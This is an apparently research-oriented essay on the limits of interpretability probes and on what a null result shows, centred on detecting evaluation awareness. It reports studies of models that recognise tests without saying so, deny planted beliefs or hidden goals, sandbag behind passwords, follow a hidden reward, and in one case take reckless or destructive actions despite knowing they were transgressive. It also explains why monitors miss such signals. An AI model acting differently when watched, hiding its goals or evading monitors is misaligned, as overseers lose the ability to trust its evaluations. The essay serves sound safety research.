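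Erasing linear information is a reasonable test of use at the last layer, because the step that follows is linear up to the softmax. It is a much weaker test at a middle layer, where an unchanged output could mean either that the model does not use the concept or that later layers use a nonlinear encoding that the erasure left in place.

### A model that beats the probes

The reverse case also occurs: a model can act on something that probes extract poorly. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the recipe study, the behaviour to predict was whether a written recipe leaves out garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything:

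| Layer | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

When asked which ingredients it would use itself, the model scored 87.8%, against the same baseline as before, 77.4%. At the last layer, the linear probe scored 9 points below the baseline, perhaps because a vector there has to help choose the next token rather than plan the whole recipe.

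The comparison was uneven because each probe read a single vector from one pass through the network, while the model made a new pass for every token of its answer and could read its own earlier words. The model's answer is closer to a second sample of the behaviour than to a report of a stored fact, since listing the ingredients for a dish is already part of writing the recipe. This matters for claims of absence because the model can compute an answer when the task requires one, even if that answer was not already stored where the probe looks.

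It is less clear that the answer concerned a constraint. The study had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid the five ingredients, after which the model left out all five for about 90% of dishes. It must have left out garlic at least that often, yet garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in the probing experiment. The paper doesn't name the model it probed, but the labels don't seem to come from one that had learned the constraint. Even if they did, a recipe may lack soy sauce because the dish never called for it. Nearly all of the best probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most from dish to dish. These doubts don't change the finding that the answer did better than the probe, since both were tested on the same recipes, but that finding rests on a single probing run.

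Models can also follow a constraint that they fail to report. When asked for ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, the constrained models named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. A developer who asked only this question could have concluded that the models had no constraint, even though they were following it in nine dishes out of ten.

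### Causal tests also need a restricted family

Probes cannot settle whether a network uses an encoding. Interventions test this by changing the encoding and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a successful test shows that the network uses the encoding depends on how freely the researcher may choose the encoding.

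They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person named first or second is the giver, and then outputs the other name. The test runs like this:

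1. Run the network on this prompt and on another in which the person named first is the giver.
2. At some layer, pass both sets of activations through an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which is supposed to put the variable into a few known coordinates.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second prompt into the first.
4. Undo φ and run the remaining layers.

The algorithm now outputs "Kristi" because the copied variable makes Juana the giver. If the network also outputs "Kristi", the two match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches over many pairs of prompts. Researchers train φ to maximize this accuracy, and most restrict φ to linear maps.

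Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Take any algorithm and any network, and suppose that:

- there are only countably many inputs
- every layer is lossless
- from every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order
- the network solves the task

Then some φ aligns the two perfectly. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a powerful enough φ can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap and produce activations that make the later layers give the same output. This result assumes the same injectivity that makes mutual information useless for probing.

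Such maps can also be learned in practice, even where the theorem does not apply. The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned to complete the sentences. When φ had eight nonlinear layers, alignment accuracy was close to perfect at every stage of the largest model's training, including before the first step, when all its weights were random. A random network has no algorithm for the task, so φ must have supplied it. With linear maps, alignment accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

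Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy but say that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. They can also miss things. A small network had learned to judge, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps could locate the intermediate step, whether the vectors within a pair are equal, in the first two layers but did substantially worse in the third. Nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in all three. A researcher who saw only the linear result might have decided that the third layer no longer represents the equality, repeating with a causal test the mistake of inferring absence from a failed linear probe. The nonlinear result alone wouldn't show how much of the success came from the network rather than the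 map.

Testing on new material helps, because the alignment maps failed on test prompts that shared no names with the training prompts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old one in the philosophy of mind. An early theory held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics objected that, with so few limits on the mapping, almost anything performs every computation, and many philosophers concluded that the theory needed stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser mappings let in too many claims about representation, and argue that generalization and prediction are the best guides to which mappings to allow. Someone who claims that a model uses a concept, or that it does not, therefore has to state which encodings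 the test considered and what its results were on new inputs.

### What philosophers require of a representation

In machine learning, any vector of activations counts as a representation, but many philosophers require more. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the meanings of "representation" used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the level of information, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that something downstream could read. At the level of use, it must influence what happens downstream. They don't rank the levels, which serve different kinds of research.

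The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object you see, but a linear decoder can't extract it. One could say that your retina represents the object for you, because your brain has the right decoder, but not for an observer with a simpler decoder. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format without that information affecting the rat's route. Baker and colleagues point out that a decoding experiment tests a guess about content and a guess about format together, so when it fails, the information may be present in another format.

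The five readings of the developer's sentence fall under these levels. A failed linear probe is evidence only about usability by linear readers. At the level of use, the sentence can be true even if every probe succeeds.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Since nobody knows how the later layers decode a property, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. To test for use, an intervention a should make every plausible stand-in g less certain about the property, while leaving probes g′ for other properties nearly unchanged:

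H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0

Here H is the entropy of a probe's output for one activation vector h. After the intervention, the model's performance should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, if the intervention removes the information that the subject of "the man with the children" is singular, the model should split its probability between "is" and "are" as the next word. If it put most of its probability on "was" instead, the intervention would have damaged something else. BERT's confusion of "and" with "rotate" passes this test.

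If a model misrepresents a property, correcting the encoding should improve its behaviour. For example, if BERT rates "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb, then changing that encoding to a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. This criterion distinguishes a model that misrepresents a property from one that has no representation of it. If the developer's model treats a test as a real conversation, it may have no representation of the difference, or it may represent this test as real. Correcting the encoding would change its behaviour only in the second case.

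Harding acknowledges that an intervention can miss the way the later layers decode a property, which would produce a false negative. Which probes could plausibly stand in for those layers is also an open problem. Linear probes and small probes are candidates, but a model's later layers need not resemble either. Harding's criterion for information is also too strong in one respect. It counts a pattern as carrying information if and only if "we can find a successful probe", so a pattern counts as carrying none whenever the search fails. But a probe's loss only puts a lower bound on the information, so a failed search doesn't show that the information is absent.

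Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents: information, which concerns what causes the state, and use, which concerns what the state causes. If a unit fires whenever the input shows a cat, that is evidence from information. If amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that is evidence from use. According to Chalmers, few philosophers think either is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves open which of several contents a state has. Chalmers also doubts that misrepresentation belongs with these two criteria, because it doesn't help determine what a state represents and is instead a test that any good theory of representation should pass.

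"Being tested" is an abstract concept of the kind that is hard to identify from information alone, and it is also only part of the proposition "I am being tested". Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a probe for the concept of a test might give a positive result when a user asks for help with an exam, when the model supposes for the sake of argument that it is being tested, or when the model has concluded that it is. The developer's sentence concerns only the last case. A probe could therefore detect the concept when the model has made no judgement about its own situation, and a probe trained to detect that judgement could fail even in a model where the concept is easy to find.

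## What a failed probe is evidence for

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents being tested, and then the probe fails. How much the failure should lower that probability depends mainly on how often such a probe would fail if the model did represent the concept. Philosophers and theorists have given seemingly conflicting answers to this.

### Evidence and proof

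Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may succeed where the child gets stuck. One failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. If every probe researchers try fails, Yetman considers this strong but defeasible evidence of absence, which later findings could overturn.

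Yetman defines information as mutual information. The claim is too strong on that definition, because the activations almost always determine the prompt. It is more plausible for information that the model's later layers could exploit. Yetman lists being exploitable in this way as a separate condition for representation.

In Corollary 16 of *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) states that if a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model must represent those inputs differently. If the outputs are the same, the representations may still differ, unless the probe preserves all the information in them.

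For example, suppose a layer computes two numbers for each conversation, and the probe reads only the first:

| | Test | Real conversation | Probe's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 3 |
| Model B | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 and 3 |
| Model C | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | 3 and 5 |

Model C must separate the two conversations, because the same vector cannot produce two different outputs. Model A also separates them and model B does not, but the probe gives the same result for A and B. In practice, every probe merges some representations this way. A classifier that outputs only yes or no loses information if the layer has more than two possible vectors.

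Mahran's result shows that when a probe fails, the concept may be absent or may be encoded in a way the probe can't detect, but one of these could still be far more likely than the other. Yetman claims only that a failed probe is strong evidence of absence, not proof. The two claims would contradict each other only if "unprovable" meant that a failed probe provides no evidence, or if "strong evidence" meant a guarantee. It is still an open question how many of the encodings a model might plausibly use are indistinguishable, to the probe, from no encoding.

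### How far a null lowers the probability

A null is a result in which the probe finds nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a probe by two rates that determine how much a null is worth. Sensitivity is the probability that the probe reports a concept that is there, and specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the concept is not there. Bayes' rule then gives

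P(encoded | null) = P(encoded) × (1 − sensitivity) / [P(encoded) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(not encoded) × specificity]

"Encoded" here has to mean encoded in a form that the rest of the model can extract, since the weaker sense is nearly always true. Take a prior probability of 0.5, a probe that finds the concept 90% of the time, and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 0.10

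A null result lowers the probability that the concept is present from 0.5 to about 0.10. A prior of 0.9 is plausible for a capable model, given how well such models recognise tests when asked, and the same result would lower that to 0.49.

The 90% probably comes from encodings that were easy to find. Suppose 30% of the ways the model might encode the concept are ones this probe finds only 20% of the time, perhaps because they spread it over many tokens. The probe then misses the concept with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31, and

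0.5 × 0.31 / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.155 / 0.63 ≈ 0.25

Running the same probe again helps less than one might expect. The table shows the probability after repeated nulls, assuming that the runs err independently once the encoding is fixed. In the last column, the probe reacts to the difficult 30% of encodings exactly as it would to no encoding:

| Nulls in a row | Finds every encoding 90% of the time | Finds 30% of encodings only 20% of the time | Cannot tell 30% of encodings from absence |
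|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the last column, the probability cannot fall below 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, however many null results there are. Mahran's corollary therefore allows for Yetman's strong evidence only if encodings that no probe can distinguish from absence were unlikely to begin with.

### Planting a signal of known strength

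Researchers estimate a probe's sensitivity by running a positive control, a test where they know the concept is present. They can also insert the concept at several strengths to find how weak the signal must be for the probe to miss it.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, did this with lists of nine sentences. They added the same vector to every word of one sentence at an early layer, then trained a linear probe on a later token to say which sentence they had changed. At strength 1, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector. In untrained networks, the probe was right this often:

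| Strength | Just after the list | 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing added) | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% |

At strength 1 the probe did hardly better than the 11.1% expected from guessing, although the sentence had changed. Rubin and colleagues also compared activations with and without the added vector, and confirmed without using a probe that such changes reach later tokens. An experimenter with only the strength 1 results could easily have concluded that the changes do not reach later tokens.

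The row for strength 0 checks for false alarms. In the pretrained network, probes scored about 14% there with nothing added, and Rubin and colleagues could not explain why. At 256 tokens, the scores for strengths 4 and 8 were 14.8% and 14.3%. These are better than guessing but no better than the score for an unaltered list, so they don't show that the probes detected anything.

Sensitivity also varies with the model and the layer. When the prompt asked which sentence had changed, the probe's accuracy at strength 1 rose from 18.3% in the untrained OLMo 3 32B to 76.9% early in training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran a positive control on a different kind of test, which removes a direction from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting a particular word. In the small model Pythia-160m, the test detected 79% of the known effects at layer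 4 and 100% at layer 8, so a developer who measures sensitivity at one layer can't assume it holds at another.

Sion had the same difficulty with the graph experiment, in which a probe looked for the branch a model did not take. After the first probe failed to read even states named in the prompt, Sion redesigned the graphs so that the untaken branch had two possible continuations, only one of which led to a reward. A new probe picked the right one 47.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. As a positive control, the probe had to identify the first state on the branch the model took, out of twelve candidates. It was right 39.9% of the time, below the 80% threshold set in advance, so Sion classed the null result as inconclusive.

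Sion then collected more data and chose the layer by its performance on the control. Accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%, while accuracy on the untaken branch was 52.1%. The two null results look almost the same, but only the second provides much evidence about the activations. But 88.6% probably overstates the probe's sensitivity to the untaken branch, because the control was an easier task. On a more closely matched task, finding the continuation of the branch that the model took, the probe scored 75.6%. The null result also depended on the order of the prompt. When the rules that distinguished the two versions of a graph came before the candidate states, the probe found the untaken continuation 70.3% of the time.

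### How often do probes find what researchers have trained in?

Training the concept into the model is a more realistic control than adding a vector to its activations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this for the developer's concept in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign shows the experimenter, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test.

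They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using detectors built on the original model. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. The best of 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, reached 0.717. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. All three were close to chance on one of the four sets.

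If a detector's scores follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.661 means it catches about 15% of recognised tests at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it then flags nothing in a single conversation, the probability that the model recognised a test would fall from 0.5 to 0.47. Some of the misses may come from the label, because the sign mostly followed the cues of exam questions and not suspicion about a user's motives. But the developer would be just as unsure what the model had recognised.

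Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, planted beliefs that a model would deny. One of their 13 models, for instance, believed that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it did not know the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. They tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers. These detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies the models were prompted to tell, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies.

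Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. When it is 0.50, the two add up to 1, so a null result is equally likely whether or not the concept is present. By Bayes' rule, a null result then leaves the prior unchanged, so it provides no evidence about whether the concept is present.

Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. A lie detector that finds no lie in such a model may well be right. A positive control therefore needs independent evidence that the planted concept is present in the model.

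Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) returned to the setting in which Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed. They trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, and the largest probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. If the probability that a model was lying started at 0.5, a null result from this probe would lower it to about 0.06. The activations did reveal such lies, even though the earlier probes had failed to detect them.

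Other studies measure whether a whole audit succeeds. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams, using several tools, found an objective that the organisers had trained into a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the organisers hid models' abilities behind a password. Probes showed some promise, but the auditors had trouble calibrating and validating them, so they could not fully trust the results. The paper also warns that models that underperform for their own reasons may be harder or easier to detect than password-locked ones.

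That warning applies to every rate in this section. A 94% detection rate for planted goals can serve as the sensitivity in Bayes' rule only if natural goals resemble planted ones in the activations. Researchers therefore have to use judgement to estimate the share of encodings unlike any they have planted, 30% in the example above, because no control can measure it.

### How large an effect could the probe have missed?

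"Not significant" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. If the developer's probe is right on 50 of 100 new conversations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its accuracy is about 58%. If it is right on 5,000 of 10,000, the limit is 50.8%. Both results are equally far from significant, but only the second rules out a modest signal for this probe. A limit that holds for every probe in the family needs much more data, as the estimation bound for usable information showed.

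Sion's second null result had a 95% interval of 48.0% to 55.7%, so the probe's accuracy on the untaken branch was probably not much above 56%. Sion decided not to run a larger follow-up experiment after calculating that it would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two percentage points.

A null result needs a power calculation even when the positive controls pass. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, detected no effect for individual listeners, and its positive controls passed. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper calls this kind of result "a negative result about nothing at all". *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from tool failures, reports the smallest effect that each of its control experiments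 could reliably detect. The observed differences were all below 3 percentage points, but the experiments could not reliably detect differences below about 17 points.

For probes, Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how many held-out examples a test needs. They assume that only a fraction α of the texts contains any sign of the concept, and that the activations for those texts form two clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. For weak signals,

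n ≈ (2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s × α))²

where z₁ is 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and z₂ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detection. If s = 1 and 30% of the texts contain a sign, the developer needs about 400 conversations. If 10% do, the number rises to about 3,600. These figures are for the best possible probe, and a trained one needs more. With fewer examples, Hai and Li say, the honest report is "underpowered", not "unbiased".

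In an experiment on six language models, using sentences about people of different genders, races, religions and ages, linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 when every sentence named the group. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of the sentences did. Likewise, if every prompt in a positive control states outright that it is a test, the probe will look much more sensitive than it is on tests with only occasional clues.

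Careless statistics can also make an upper limit too low. Hai and Li split the same data five ways and found that treating the five results as independent raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%. The same mistake would make a confidence interval too narrow, and so rule out effects that the data allow.

### Reporting several probe families together

Yetman's argument is about the failure of all attempted probes, so it matters how much those probes differ. Mahran proves that another observer adds discriminating power only if it distinguishes inputs that none of the existing observers can tell apart.

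Suppose the developer in the Bayesian example adds a second kind of probe, which finds the easy encodings 90% of the time and the difficult ones 80% of the time, again with 5% false alarms. If both kinds of probe fail, and their errors are independent once the encoding is fixed, the probability falls to 0.06. Two failures of the original probe would leave it at 0.18.

Different methods can still share a weakness. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to signal when it recognized a test, but none of their ten linear probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts reliably detected that recognition. They built all of these on the original model, so all of them may have missed whatever the fine-tuning changed. In the Othello experiments, the linear probes for black and white pieces shared a different weakness, their choice of labels. Probes used to support a claim that a concept is absent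 should therefore differ in training data and labels, as well as in layer, token position and type of classifier.

The developer should report every result, including the successes. If ten independent probes each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will detect a concept that isn't there. One success among ten is therefore weak evidence of presence and should be tested on new data. But a claim of absence would be weaker if the developer left out that success, or excluded the large probes because of their low selectivity.

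## Which kind of absence a safety claim needs

A developer can report every probe along with its controls and its statistical power and still draw the wrong conclusion, because "the model lacks this concept" can stand behind several different safety claims. They differ in who or what would read the concept if it were there:

| Safety claim | Reader | What the reader can compute | Closest earlier measure |
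|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot tell that it is being tested" | The model's own later layers | Whatever the frozen network computes, at every token of the prompt and the reply | Usable information, with the frozen network as part of the reader |
| "The model does not act on this objective" | The parts of the network that produce the behaviour | Only what their present weights do with the encoding | The effect of changing the encoding |
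| "We have removed the dangerous knowledge" | Someone who has the weights and can train them further | Whatever a given training budget allows | Excess description length |
| "Our monitor would have seen it" | The monitor | One fixed function, often a weighted sum | The probe's sensitivity in a positive control |

### "The model cannot tell that it is being tested"

The developer whose linear probe scored 50% wanted to make roughly this claim. But the claim depends on what the model itself can use, and the model can use more information than a probe. All its remaining layers draw on every position, and once it starts to reply, it also processes its own output. In the recipe study, a model's answer, written over several tokens, predicted its behaviour better than any probe at the end of the prompt. A null result would therefore have to cover the whole reply to support the claim.

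The claim is often false for recent models. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish tests from ordinary use in an open-weight model. In 2026, Anthropic published figures for its own models, using a method that translates activations into text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and produces a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and has to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average error

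E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. A text that omits something important about h leads to a bad reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The method needs no labels, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance how the model divides up its concepts. A wrong guess of that kind is what made the first linear probes on Othello-GPT fail.

To look for evaluation awareness in a transcript, the researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

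Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports some results for Claude Opus 4.6. The explanations showed signs of awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test in which the model could take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. In another test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer. It declined without voicing any suspicion, but one explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

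Nobody can check such readouts against what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should affect the belief. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, for example, the measured awareness of being tested fell as expected. The readouts indicated awareness in two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

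Figures for later models are higher, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In June 2026 Anthropic called the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant, and added that the model does not always say when it is aware. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

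It would be a mistake to conclude that the model was unaware in the remaining transcripts. The notes on Mythos Preview break its results down by turn:

| What the turn showed | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The last two rows can serve as a rough positive control. Excluding unclear turns, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns. The internal reading also showed awareness in 0.3% of turns, or about 27% of those where the model voiced it. Some of the missed turns may be ones where the model mentioned the possibility of a test without taking it seriously. But if 27% were the true sensitivity and the false-alarm rate were 5%, finding no internal signs in a turn would lower the probability of awareness only from 0.5 to about 0.43.

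Sampling can cause further misses. If signs of awareness occurred at 1% of a long response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would contain none about 60% of the time. The explanations also lose information, because the reconstructor can recover only 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations from them. A yes-or-no concept could easily account for less than 1% of that variance.

A developer who wants to make this claim would probably do better to improve the tests than to add probes. When the tests are word-for-word replays of real conversations, no reader, including the model, can tell the two apart. But replays only cover the model's next reply. Once the model does something that didn't happen in the original, the developer has to simulate how the world responds, and the simulation may reveal that this is a test.

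For such tests, the developer can estimate the ceiling by asking people and several strong models, including the one under test, to sort test transcripts from real ones. If their accuracy is always close to 50%, the model's later layers probably can't do much better. This evidence still rests on readers failing, but these readers are far more capable than a linear probe.

### "The model does not act on this"

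Most developers could accept a model that recognizes every test, as long as this didn't affect its behavior. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave. A claim of evaluation invariance requires absence of use, and it can be true even if any linear probe could read the concept.

How much use matters depends on its effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test transcripts, and that recognizing a test always stops it. If it recognizes 43% of tests, it misbehaves in 1/0.57, or 1.75%, of the others, and the developer should expect about that rate in real use. If it recognizes 90%, the expected rate is 10%. If recognition has no effect, 1% was the right number all along. (All this assumes that the tests it recognizes are otherwise like the ones it doesn't.)

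cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it contains little or no estimate of this effect, neither its size nor its direction. The 43% looks at first like a measure of use. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Only a score of 6 or more counts, and it requires readouts that connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A model that noticed the test and carried on regardless should score between 2 and 5, so the share of transcripts with some awareness may well be above 43%.

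However, a connection in the readouts does not establish an effect, because a readout can name an influence that changed nothing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood points out that nobody can observe, while a model is running, what it would have said without a given influence. To find out, one has to change the encoding and run the model again.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy setting. The user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a reward function that pays for even ones. Without that system prompt, the model always gives an odd number. With it, the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The test of use went as follows:

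1. Take the activation at the last character of the reward function's closing tag, and generate its explanation.
2. Edit the explanation so that even numbers bring a penalty instead of a reward.
3. Run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, and subtract one vector from the other.
4. Average the difference over five explanations, add it to the model's activations at that one token, and let the model answer.

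Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than after adding a random vector. Every answer was still a number. The edited text mentioned only a penalty, so it could not simply have promoted the word "odd". This is good evidence that the model's belief about the reward influenced its choice.

A null result from the same method would be harder to interpret. In another experiment, the model finished a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Replacing the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation changed the ending only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly. A weaker edit would have changed nothing, even though the model was using the plan.

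Absence of use also holds only for the prompts on which someone tested it. One could measure the effect of an edit by how far it shifts the probabilities of the model's replies:

effect = E[KL(p(reply | prompt) ‖ p(reply | prompt, edited activations))]

Suppose a hidden objective affects the reply to only one prompt in 10,000, and removing the objective shifts that reply by 5 bits. The average effect across all the prompts is 0.0005 bits, which almost anyone would round to zero. Anyone who claims that a model doesn't act on an objective should therefore state which prompts the claim covers, and include prompts chosen because the objective would be likely to affect the reply.

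The timing of a signal can provide some evidence that takes less work to get. In a case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. References to deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this interpretation. The model had computed 491 while reading the question, and that result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

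For some concepts, the problem is that a model has them but doesn't use them to restrain its actions. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5 indicate that when the model took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, it was aware that they were transgressive, but this awareness didn't stop it.

### "We have removed the dangerous knowledge"

Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the model then fails every question on the subject. Any remaining knowledge is in the weights. Losslessness guarantees that the activations preserve the prompt, but it doesn't show what the weights contain. The concern is that someone could obtain the weights and train them further to recover the knowledge, using whatever data and computing power they can get.

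Unlearning methods have often failed against someone who can retrain the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining data did not contain the tested facts, so the weights must still have held them.

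Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the data before training. Their models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against someone who can find it with a search engine.

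Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a definition that fits the problem. The reachability of a model with weights θ is

Reach_B(θ) = sup E[J(A_B(θ;U))]

Here J is the score on some task, A_B is a training procedure with budget B, and U is the randomness in training. The supremum (sup) is over all the procedures the analyst allows, so the expression is the best average score anyone could reach from this starting point with those procedures and that budget.

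A model's current score can be a very poor guide to how well it will do after further training. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, an open language model. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%.

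They also trained checkpoints with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. In one experiment, two learners, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, trained on exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

| Source of the responses | Learner | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
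| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

In the second row, a single run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of mean gain. The definition of reachability uses the average over runs, but an attacker who can check the results would train 16 copies and keep the best. For a claim about removed knowledge, the best run's gain is therefore more relevant than the mean.

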